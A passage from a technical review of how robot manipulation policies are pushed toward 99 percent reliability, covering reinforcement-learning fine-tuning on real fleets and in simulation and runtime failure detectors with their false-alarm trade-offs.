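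Chen and colleagues used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on three tasks: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other before setting it down. They started with two hours of demonstrations per task. The policy then made 100 attempts at each task, a program labelled the attempts, and the researchers uploaded everything for retraining. They did this twice.

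CLIFT scores each image for progress, quality and safety with a reward model instead of training a value function. The researchers built the reward model by having GPT-5.5 propose several sets of scores and keeping those that best matched 100 human comparisons between attempts. To judge an action chunk, a program finds moments in other attempts with similar camera images. The chunk gets the positive label if its score over the next 1.8 seconds is in the top 30 percent of that group. Because the program compares similar moments, a decent action in a difficult position can still count as good.

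Chen and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which keeps the best 30 percent of whole attempts as extra demonstrations and throws away the rest. On the box and the bottle, the two methods did about equally well. On the plate handover they didn't:

| Task | Demonstrations only | CLIFT with labelled chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 93% | 100% |
| Inserting a bottle | 70% | 98% |
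| Plate handover | 53% | 96% |

Training on only the best attempts brought the plate handover to about 84 percent success. The researchers' explanation is that this simpler method wastes the many failures a difficult task produces. A robot that picks up the plate perfectly and then drops it during the handover has still produced a good example of picking up a plate. CLIFT uses the pickup as a positive example and the drop as a negative one.

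That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. The first policy succeeded in 53 of 100 attempts, so a method that keeps only 30 attempts must discard at least 23 successes. CLIFT therefore had more than three times as much robot data as that method, including more successes, and it also had labels on individual chunks. A comparison with a policy trained on all 53 successful attempts would show how much the failures added.

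The difference between 84 and 96 percent is unlikely to arise by chance over 100 trials each. However, the plate task used the same five starting layouts in practice and in testing, so the result shows that the robot learned to handle those five, but not that it can hand over a plate from anywhere on the table. Even a robot that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials, as on the box task, could have a failure rate of 3 percent.

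CLIFT's short window may also miss some delayed mistakes. If a bad grasp causes no visible trouble for five seconds, only a reward model that recognises the grasp itself as bad can catch it. RECAP's value function makes predictions through to the end of the episode, but it has to learn from whole-episode outcomes which early mistakes lead to later failures.

The base model mattered a great deal. With the same data and labels, π0.5 improved only from 5 to 30 percent on the plate handover. It often missed the plate and carried on with an empty hand, whereas the Gemini model learned to retry after a failed insertion, a behavior that no demonstration had shown.

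### Learning from a whole fleet

Failures become rarer as a policy improves, but a fleet partly makes up for this by producing them faster than a single robot would. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to one shared policy. The robots restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes, and people stepped in when necessary. The robots received new versions of the policy as training continued.

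Like RECAP, this system learns from successes, failures and corrections, but it doesn't treat every correction as good. A correction earns a reward only if the episode ends in success. A second network learns from these rewards to score possible actions, and training shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones.

After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score over eight tasks was 0.95. On the four longest tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for demonstrations alone, 0.73 for HG-DAgger and 0.77 for the researchers' own version of RECAP. In the long tasks, a step that works on the second try earns half a point, so these scores are not success rates. A score of 0.91 could mean that every step eventually worked but 18 percent needed a second try, or that 9 percent of steps failed completely.

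*Learning from Fleet Experience* takes a simpler approach for the stage after corrections. Its method, FERT, imitates only the fleet's successful attempts and uses the failures to decide which parts of those successes to practise most. When an attempt fails, a program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end. It then finds the ten stretches of successful attempts in which the images and arm positions developed most similarly, and makes them appear more often in training. If one robot fails to align a charger, for instance, the policy gets extra practice on the moments when other robots aligned it correctly.

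FERT raised average success on the five tasks from 81.0 to 97.3 percent, with no new demonstrations or corrections. That is well above the 80.6 percent that people achieved by remote control, so a robot that imitates its own best attempts can outperform the people who taught it. One round of the researchers' own version of RECAP, run from the same starting policies, averaged about 86 percent. On phone packing, it scored 75.0 percent, slightly below the starting policy.

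Together, these comparisons suggest that RECAP's gains depend on details that are hard to reproduce. Neither is a decisive test, because both research groups adapted RECAP to other models and data and had more reason to tune their own methods.

With FERT, success on phone packing rose from 86.7 percent with 16 robots to 98.3 percent with 96, each practising for the same length of time. Six times the experience therefore cut the failure rate eightfold. If that trend continued, a further tenfold cut would take only about seven times as much experience, far less than the scaling results for demonstrations suggest. This estimate is uncertain because the 96-robot policy failed just twice in 120 trials, and its true failure rate could be as high as 5 percent. In that case, a tenfold cut would take closer to 80 times as much experience.

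With only eight robots, FERT made the policy worse on two tasks, perhaps because so few robots had too little successful experience to match the failures. This is especially a problem for rare situations. If no robot has ever handled a situation successfully, FERT has nothing suitable to retrieve, and a person still has to demonstrate what to do.

FERT also needs people to judge each attempt and reset the scene. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so with 96 robots, an attempt ends about every 1.6 seconds. On a production line, the next part may arrive automatically and a camera could classify the outcome. But any failure the camera misclassified as a success would then become an example for the whole fleet to imitate.

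## Can trial-and-error practice carry a policy past 99 percent?

RECAP, CLIFT and FERT all train a policy by imitation on practice attempts that a program has labelled or selected. Policy-gradient methods more directly raise or lower the probability of each action, according to how much better or worse it turned out than expected.

### Training a policy that turns noise into actions

To make an action more likely, the training program has to compute how likely the policy was to choose it. That is hard for many current policies, including π0.5 and Humanoid's, because they generate a motion by starting with random numbers, called noise, and adjusting them in several small steps. The motion's probability therefore depends on all the starting numbers that could have led to it, and Humanoid considers that probability impractical to compute during training.

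The usual solution is to add a little fresh noise to the steps. If $\mu$ is the value the policy would have moved to and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the step ends at $x = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ comes from a bell curve. The probability of a single step is now easy to calculate:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

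Training multiplies this gradient by the advantage $A$, which measures how much better the attempt went than a value function had predicted. Suppose $x$ is the height at which the gripper closes. The policy aims for 10 millimetres, and the noise makes it 12. Training then moves the aim towards 12 if the grasp goes better than predicted, and away from 12 if it goes worse. One good result may be luck, but over many attempts the shifts due to luck tend to cancel out, while the useful ones add up.

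Most of the systems below limit the size of each update with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. For every step, PPO computes the ratio $r$ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability when the robot made the attempt. It then maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, there is no further gain from raising a good action's probability, or lowering a bad one's, by more than 20 percent. This makes it hard for a small batch of attempts to change the policy drastically.

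Small errors in $r$ can still disrupt training. Humanoid's robots compute actions on a different chip from the one used for training, and the same network gives slightly different probabilities on each. Recomputing the probabilities on the training machine made learning faster and more stable. A separate problem was that the reward didn't depend on how smoothly one action chunk continued the last. Over a long run, the arm that wasn't doing the task slowly drifted out of place, and training eventually broke down. Humanoid fixed this with an extra penalty.

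### Near-perfect results on narrow tasks

By 2021, reinforcement learning had passed 99 percent on a real robot, though on a narrow task. Policies trained with demonstrations, practice and a few human corrections plugged in three kinds of industrial connector, succeeding in 99.8 percent of 13,096 trials. The gripper already held the plug and started near the socket. Most failures involved the USB connector, which has a loose metal part inside the socket.

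*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to a dozen tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Its system, HIL-SERL, trains a network to predict the eventual reward of each action. This network can learn from old attempts as well as new ones, so the robot needs much less practice than with PPO. On most tasks, a person takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck.

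After one to two and a half hours of training per task, or six for the timing belt, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Imitation policies, most of them trained with the same amount of human help, averaged a 49.7 percent success rate. Without human corrections, success fell to 48 percent on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard, even with ten times as many demonstrations.

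Luo and colleagues suggest that this reliability comes from practice at getting back on course. They plotted the gripper's positions as the policy learned to insert the memory card. Over time, these formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, and the policy had practised recovering from each position within it. The corresponding plot for HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, was more diffuse.

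A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a failure rate of 3 percent. In most of HIL-SERL's assembly tasks, the robot began with the part already in its gripper, and each policy did only one task. HIL-SERL is strong evidence that a few hours of practice can remove the common failures from a short, well-defined task, but it doesn't show how to get the same result for a long task with varied objects.

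### Adding a small correction to a fixed policy

Large policies that output action chunks are difficult to train by reinforcement learning. Residual reinforcement learning avoids the problem by leaving the large policy unchanged and training a small network to correct it. The robot executes

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{correction}},$$

and the small network sees both the current observation and the action that the base policy proposes.

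In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a humanoid with two five-fingered hands entirely in the real world. The base policy plans each chunk from one image, but the small network corrects every action using the latest image, so the robot can react in the middle of a chunk. The team can also cap the size of the corrections, which makes practice safer.

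Recent results show large gains, but from low starting points. In *CANDO* (2026), residual training raised a two-armed robot's average success rate on four tasks from 40 to 87.5 percent. Each task had only 20 test trials, with the objects always in the same positions. A different method, from *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), raised success from 70 to 100 percent on inserting a peg and from 20 to 75 percent on assembling pipes, again over 20 trials.

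Residual training makes small corrections to a base policy, which can't turn a bad approach into a good one. When Luo and colleagues tried it on three of their tasks, it reached 97 percent success on flipping an object in a pan but zero on the memory card and dashboard tasks, where they say the base policy was too poor. Residual training is therefore better suited to a policy that already does roughly the right thing and misses by a few millimetres. Many of a 95 percent policy's failures may be small misses like these, but some may have other causes, such as grasping the wrong object, that small corrections won't fix.

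### RL-100

The most complete test of practice on real robots comes from Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*. They trained a separate policy for each of eight tasks in three stages:

1. The policy learns by imitation, from an average of 126 demonstrations per task.
2. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot collects a batch of attempts, and training improves the policy on the recordings without moving the robot. A learned model predicts how each updated policy would perform, and the program keeps the update only if the predicted score rises by at least 5 percent. The robot then collects another batch, and the cycle repeats.
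3. In a brief online stage, the robot practises with the current policy and PPO updates it from these fresh attempts.

The offline and online stages use the same PPO objective, so the policy doesn't get worse when training moves from one to the other. Online practice comes last because it takes the most work per attempt. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) describes the purpose of online practice as raising reliability from about 95 percent to above 99 percent.

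| Task | Imitation | After offline stage | After online stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into a slot | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring nuts from a cup | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a nut | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Removing the squeezed orange | 76% | 86% | 100% |
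| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| Average | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

The imitation column shows the stronger of two baselines. The process took about 14 hours of data collection per task, including the demonstrations. It also made the robots fast. On the block task, the robot finished 20 times while the person who had recorded the demonstrations finished 17 times.

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes. Lei's post of October 2025 reported an earlier version of the results, with 900 successes in 900 episodes on seven tasks, and the later version adds box folding. Of the 1,000 episodes, 450 used a form of the policy that generates an action in ten steps, and 550 used a faster form that needs only one. Most combinations of task and policy had only 50 episodes, so their failure rates could still be as high as 5.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the most tested combination,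 towel folding with the fast policy, which had 250. For safety reasons, Lei and colleagues didn't test the fast policy on removing the orange, because the policy made sudden changes of pose worse.

These results make it likely that practice raised the average success rate across tasks above 99 percent under test conditions, but they don't show that any individual policy exceeds 99 percent.

Success fell to an average of 90 percent across six changes that the policies hadn't practised, such as water instead of nuts, a towel of a new shape or extra objects on the table. After one to three hours of further training on three larger changes, the robots succeeded every time with a new towel and a reversed arrangement of bowling pins, but only 60 percent of the time with a new pouring container. When people pulled at the towel or pushed the box while the robot worked, the policies succeeded 96 percent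 of the time on average. Practice evidently prepares a policy better for recovering from disturbances than for handling new objects.

The juicing robot also served visitors in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure, which is a good sign that the policies work outside the laboratory. The robot had learned two steps, placing the orange and removing it, and it pressed the lever by replaying a recorded motion. If it made a drink every two minutes, it made 210 drinks, and that many without a failure rules out only failure rates above 1.4 percent per drink.

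### KinetIQ Ascend

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* (mid-2026) applies PPO to a VLA, a larger kind of policy, on tasks from the company's commercial work. Training ran around the clock on Humanoid's two-armed robots.

| Task | What the rate counts | Before | After | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over water bottles | Episodes | 80% | 98% | About 3 days |
| Lifting totes with both arms | Episodes | 77.6% | 98.9% | About 4 days |
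| Picking up bearing rings | Grasp attempts | 60% | 67% | About 5 days |

In less than a week, failures fell tenfold on the bottles and twentyfold on the totes. Humanoid used the same method and settings for the totes as for the earlier tasks, which suggests the method needs little tuning. But neither success rate is past 99 percent, and the company's account gives no trial counts. If the 98 percent came from 100 trials, the true rate could be from 93 to 99.8 percent.

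Much of Humanoid's work went into speed. It used a speed curriculum, in which the robot practises at a slightly higher speed until its success rate recovers, and then speeds up again. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 at the original speed to about 0.4 at 1.25 times that speed, then recovered with practice. It fell and recovered again at 1.5 times the original speed. If the robot had gone straight to that speed, the policy would have had too few successes to learn from.

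During training, the force cut-off at the wrist also ends the episode when the robot pushes too hard, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned by finishing. The policy therefore learned to avoid hard contact, and the cut-off triggered less and less often as training went on.

Practice on one part of a task didn't damage the rest. Humanoid trained only the picking stage for the bearing rings, and the robot could still carry them to the conveyor, at the higher speed. A team can therefore spend its robot time on the hardest step. Practice with water bottles alone also raised throughput by 40 percent on snack cans and 13 percent on small bags. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) also focuses on the parts of a task that need precision, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

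### Will robot time alone close the gap?

The company Humanoid argues that more robot time is all it needs to reach 99.9 percent. Its main evidence is a graph of reward during training on one task, in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated curve rises to 100 percent, and the real curve follows it over the range the company has run so far.

The two curves would look almost the same at this stage even if they were about to separate. Suppose the real robot fails 0.5 percent of the time from causes that the simulator leaves out and that practice doesn't remove, such as glare or a sticky part. When the simulated policy fails 2 percent of the time, the real one fails 2.5 percent. Telling these rates apart would take about 13,800 episodes in simulation and as many on the real robot. When the simulated policy's failure rate gets down to 0.1 percent, the real one's is still 0.6 percent. At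 a station that runs 2,000 cycles a day, that means 12 daily failures instead of 2.

Even without such a floor, the time needed depends on how practice removes failures. If the failure rate $q$ falls by the same fraction every day, the tote task would go from 98.9 to 99.9 percent in about three more days. But the robot may learn mainly from its failures, and they become rarer as it improves. If each failure removes the same fraction of the remaining failure rate, then

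$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -c\,q^2,$$

and $1/q$ grows by a constant amount per day. On the tote task it grew from 4.5 to 91 in four days, or about 22 a day. Getting to 1,000, which is 99.9 percent, would then take another six weeks.

Both calculations fit the two published success rates for totes, so we can't tell from those rates which is more accurate. If the failure rate has no floor, Humanoid's claim is plausible, because six weeks of practice is reasonable for a task that a company will repeat at many sites. Humanoid could test the claim by continuing one of these runs until the success rate levels off or the policy passes a test of several thousand episodes.

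### What gets harder near the top

A policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time fails once in 1,000 attempts on average. RL-100's online stage used about 400 attempts per task and started from a 91.8 percent success rate, so it would have had around 33 failures per task to learn from if the policy hadn't improved along the way. At 99.9 percent, there is a two in three chance that 400 attempts would contain no failures.

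Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the value function predicts a reward of $p$ at the start, so a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. At 80 percent success, those are 0.2 and −0.8. At 99.9 percent, they are 0.001 and −0.999, so a batch of successes barely changes the policy. When a failure occurs, the value function has very few examples from which to learn which of several hundred actions caused it.

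Speed can then influence training more than reliability does, as it can with RECAP's reward. Humanoid discounts later rewards, so if finishing a second sooner raised the value of a success by 1 percent, training would favour the faster motion even if it caused almost one extra failure in 100 episodes. For a policy that was 99.9 percent reliable, failures would become about ten times as common.

A policy can also lose the ability to recover from mistakes because it rarely needs to. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, saw this in simulation. Once the robot grasped objects reliably on the first try, it seldom practised recovering from a miss and gradually got worse at it. They solved the problem by knocking the object out of place at random moments after the robot had touched it. Without these artificial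 failures, real-world success fell only from 100 to 95 percent, because most first grasps worked, but a 5-point loss is large at such high reliability.

Labelling errors also become more serious as reliability rises. For all but one of the tasks in *RL-100*, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which is too slow for tens of thousands of episodes. Luo and colleagues used an image classifier that was generally more than 95 percent accurate. Even if a much better classifier wrongly rejected only 1 percent of successes, in 1,000 episodes at 99.9 percent reliability it would label about ten successes as failures and correctly identify at most one real failure. The actions that training discouraged would then mostly be ones that had worked.

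Scoring failures as successes can teach the policy to game the reward. If a part resting crookedly on the hole looks seated in the camera image, and leaving it crooked is faster, training will favour leaving it crooked. Humanoid found that rewarding many kinds of partial progress gives the policy more ways to game the reward, so it mainly rewards completed tasks and penalises a few errors that are easy to detect, such as a bad grasp.

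Someone or something also has to reset the scene. Luo and colleagues used scripted motions or a person, and Lei and colleagues name resets as a remaining bottleneck. Exploration can also raise the failure rate, because it means trying different actions, and when a policy is nearly perfect, most changes make it worse. If the added noise raised the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the station would have 18 more failures a day. Exploration also causes collisions and wear, so Humanoid needs both the force cut-off and arms that give way on contact.

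A fleet of a hundred stations at 99.9 percent reliability would still produce about 200 failures a day. Humanoid plans to keep training its robots after delivery, treating each rescue by a supervisor as a sign that the robot failed. These rescues would label the failures that people notice, at the sites where they happen. Humanoid has yet to show that customers will accept the extra failures that exploration causes.

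### Practice in simulation

A simulator avoids most of these obstacles. It can detect directly whether the part is in the hole, it resets instantly, and it has no physical gearbox that could break. It can also start an episode from any state, so a policy can practise a rare situation thousands of times.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called OmniReset in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. It starts training episodes at different stages of a task, such as when the robot is reaching for an object, has its gripper beside the object, already holds it, or has almost finished the task. The policy first learns to complete nearly finished tasks, then learns the earlier stages, without any demonstrations.

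Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, combined such starting points with a rule for choosing among them. If the policy succeeds from a given start with probability $p$, the program picks it with a weight of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A start from which the policy succeeds half the time gets about 16 times as much practice as one from which it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. This directly addresses the scarcity of failures, provided the simulator contains the situations that cause them.

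With this method, one policy learned all 20 tasks on a standard assembly board, including plugs, gears and nuts, and reached 98.2 percent success in training. It learned useful tricks, such as putting down a peg held by the middle and picking it up again near one end. The researchers rewarded the policy only for finishing, with a small penalty for forceful or jerky motion. When they added rewards for getting close and lining up the part, success fell to 17.8 percent, possibly because those rewards favoured different half-finished solutions on different parts.

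The result is impressive but still below 99 percent, despite a vast amount of practice. The average also includes episodes that began with the part nearly in place. Other policies assembled several parts in one episode. With ten parts, they succeeded 84 percent of the time, or about 98.3 percent per part if failures were independent. All of these tests were in simulation, where the policy received the shapes and positions of the parts without camera errors.

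Yin and colleagues did try their policies on a real robot. They first trained policies that knew the exact position of every object, then used 80,000 simulated episodes from these to train policies that relied on camera images:

| Policy and setting | Inserting a peg | Screwing in a table leg | Inserting a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera images, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
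| Camera images, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |

Much of the loss on the peg and the leg came from switching to camera images while still in simulation. Simulated success rates were also a poor predictor of real ones here. The drawer was the easiest task for the camera policy in simulation but by far the hardest on the real robot, while the success rate on the peg improved. Even on the peg, the robot succeeded on its first try only 22 percent of the time and otherwise had to drop the peg and grasp it again.

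Policies can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to push a football learned to strike the table hard with its hand and trap the ball. This worked in simulation because of how the simulator handled contact, but it would be dangerous on a real robot.

SCORE starts with a policy trained on real demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. A second network learns in simulation to choose the normally random noise that the policy turns into actions, and adds a small correction. Nearly every action therefore stays close to one the original policy could have produced from real data, which leaves little room for behavior that works only in the simulator. On eight real tasks with a multi-fingered hand, average success rose from 37.8 to 89.9 percent without any practice on the real robot. *Achieve What You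 Imagined* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a learned world model and reports a smaller gain on four real tasks, from 43.4 to 75.1 percent.

SCORE works only if the original demonstrations contain the right behaviour somewhere. For a task where the robot picks up a small cube, Yu and colleagues added either 40 more clean grasps or 40 recordings of a person missing or dropping the cube and trying again. The retries didn't improve the original policy. But after practice in simulation, the policy trained with the retries succeeded every time, compared with 40 percent of the time for the one trained with only clean grasps.

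None of these transferred policies averages above 90 percent on real robots, so simulation has so far been more useful for making a weak policy good than for removing the last failures. Humanoid's software can already collect attempts from simulators and physical robots in the same training run, and the company wants to explore this further. Simulators could supply plenty of practice on known failures while attempts on real robots continued to reveal new ones.

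## Can a robot notice a failure in time to recover from it?

Practice removes many failures, and a robot can sometimes repair the ones that remain. To do that it needs a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the policy at work and raises an alarm when it seems to be failing. The formula for a stage with one recovery attempt also applies to the whole task, which succeeds with probability

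$$p + (1-p)\,d\,r,$$

where $d$ is now the chance that the monitor catches a failure while it is still repairable. With $p$ (the policy's own success rate) at 0.95, $d$ at 0.9 and $r$ (the chance that the recovery works) at 0.95, that is 99.3 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent requires $d\,r = 0.98$, so detection and recovery would each have to work about 99 percent of the time. A policy that already succeeds 99 percent of the time needs only $d\,r = 0.9$.

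Irreparable failures lower $d$. If one failure in twenty breaks the part, $d$ can't exceed 0.95, and a policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time without recovery can't exceed 99.75 percent even if it recovers from all the remaining failures.

### Why a second attempt is likelier to fail

A robot fails mostly on hard items, so its success rate on a second attempt is usually lower than on the first. Suppose 90 percent of the items in a bin are easy and the robot picks them up 99 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are hard and it picks them up 59 percent of the time. Its overall success rate on the first attempt is 95 percent. But 82 percent of the failures involve hard items, so a second attempt works only 66 percent of the time. After three attempts, the robot still fails on about one item in 145, compared with one in 8,000 if the attempts were independent.

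Giving policies more time doesn't help much. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, doubled the time limit for three vision-language-action models on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, and success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

### Sentinel

Agia and colleagues introduced a monitor called Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). It combines two checks because some policies fail erratically, jittering between two ways around an obstacle, while others stall or put an object in the wrong place without moving erratically.

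The check for erratic behaviour uses the overlap between action chunks:

1. The policy predicts $h$ actions, executes the first $k$, and predicts again. The old and new chunks both cover the next $h-k$ steps.
2. Two single predictions may differ for harmless reasons, since a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side picks a side at random. The monitor therefore samples many chunks at both moments and computes a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the two sets over the shared steps.
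3. It adds up these distances from the start of the episode. After $j$ re-predictions, the total is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),$$

where $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the older prediction for the shared steps and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the newer one.

4. It raises an alarm when $\eta$ passes a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that 95 percent of a set of successful runs stay below it. Agia used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real robot.

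To detect calm failures, a vision-language model receives the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. A glass dropped from a metre hits the floor in under half a second, so this check is useful only for slow failures such as stalling. The model also needs video, because it classified every successful run as a failure when it received only a single image.

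| Test | Consistency check alone: failures caught (false alarms) | Full Sentinel: failures caught (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, mostly erratic failures | 99% (6%) | 100% (13%) |
| Covering an object, simulated, calm failures | 12% (7%) | 88% (11%) |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% (10%) | 100% (10%) |

The second row shows why Sentinel needs both checks. The false alarms in the first row show the drawback of combining them, since a mistake by either check interrupts a good run. The real-robot test had ten failures and ten successes. Sentinel caught all ten failures, but with so few trials its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

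Agia also tested monitors that raise an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar. With boxes of new sizes, the monitors flagged every successful run, because an unfamiliar scene often doesn't lead to failure.

### Later detectors

Other groups later tested Sentinel's consistency check, without the system's vision-language half, and got mixed results. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the check took 1.45 seconds of computing per time step. In nearly all of that paper's tests, the alarm came after a typical successful run would have ended. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the check, with fewer samples, worked well on the VLA π0-FAST but no better than chance on π0.

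Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from those runs into numbers that follow a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation produces numbers far from the centre of the curve, and the failure score is their squared distance from that centre. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds per step.

FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing scores 50 percent. Both figures use whichever version did best in each test, and a team choosing one version in advance would probably do slightly worse.

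The detector in *SAFE* uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA). In each of several VLAs, the features moved into the same region during failing runs, whatever the task, so a small network can learn to recognise that region and detect failures on new tasks. In simulation, given one failed and one successful run of a new task, the detector gave the failed run a higher failure score 78 percent of the time. It adds less than a millisecond of computing time.

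This method needs failed runs for training, 30 per task in the real-robot experiment, but a highly reliable policy produces very few. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs and little extra computing. It combines internal features with a consistency check on action chunks the policy has already generated.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to warn of failure before the robot moves. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current images. Another predicts what the images will show after the proposed actions and estimates the risk from that prediction. The prediction adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy already takes. Balanced accuracy averaged 80 percent both in simulation and on three real tasks, ranging from 71 percent for folding cloth to 90 percent for stacking plates.

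Failure detectors do better when trained on many examples from the tasks they will monitor. Landeg and Tambe trained one on 14,000 simulated episodes of π0.5, including 676 failures. On new episodes of the same tasks, it caught 80 percent of failures with false alarms in 2 percent of successful runs. It could also catch 96 percent of failures, but with false alarms in 6.1 percent of successful runs.

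### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and a monitor catches 95 percent of failures and misfires on 5 percent of good runs. It catches 9.5 failures and interrupts 49.5 good runs, which makes about 59 alarms, 50 of them false. The same monitor gets less useful as the policy improves:

| Policy's success rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
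|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 100 | 2% |

If every alarm calls a person, the station whose policy succeeds 99 percent of the time makes 118 calls a day for 20 failures. If an alarm only triggers an automatic retry, a false alarm may waste a few seconds, unless the retry ruins an episode that was going well.

Landeg and Tambe give a formula for this trade-off. Let $S$ and $F$ be the shares of episodes that would succeed and fail without help. If the system rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by $cF - bS$. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2 percent of the time without help, so spoiling 1 percent of its successes would have lowered the success rate even if the system had rescued every failure.

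In the example above, suppose that recovery works on 90 percent of the failures caught. With a 99 percent policy, the system helps only if it spoils fewer than about one in six of the good runs it interrupts. With a 99.9 percent policy, the limit is about one in 58. As the policy improves, recovery must therefore spoil a smaller share of the good runs it interrupts.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It still detected 91 percent of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version in which either signal was enough. But its results vary by task. When Liu and colleagues tested FIPER on real robots, its balanced accuracy was 80 percent for picking up cubes and 51 percent for folding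 cloth.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Most of these detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which limits false alarms even if the failure score is poor. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and used the largest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of raising a false alarm.

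By the same reasoning, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 requires 999 successful runs. The 5 percent limit is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected. Any one set has up to a 14 percent chance of producing a true false-alarm rate above 10 percent.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. Even a useless monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would also require failed runs for calibration. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how often the policy fails.

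Even the limit on false alarms can fail under distribution shift, because new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as causes of this shift. Xu and colleagues tested a real towel-folding robot with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. Some detectors, with thresholds set under normal conditions, flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, though, so the alarms had some basis. A factory could also use a sudden rise in alarms as a sign that something in the workplace has changed.

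One remedy is to include changed conditions in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. With π0 on a real robot, this raised the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of the runs were failures, so calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the new detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the same rule. The method also doesn't restore a formal guarantee, since a factory can change in ways that the added runs didn't cover.

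### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to back up and try again. Landeg and Tambe's controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path, reopening the gripper if it had closed, and then lets the same policy continue. On LIBERO-Long, this cut the failures of three VLAs by 19 to 48 percent. For π0.5, success rose from 94.7 to 96.3 percent, but the gain was only 0.7 points on the random seeds that were not used to choose the settings.

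A more sensitive alarm with a longer retreat lowered π0.5's success rate to 92.8 percent, below its rate with no monitor. The retreats use up time and can disturb objects that were in the right place.

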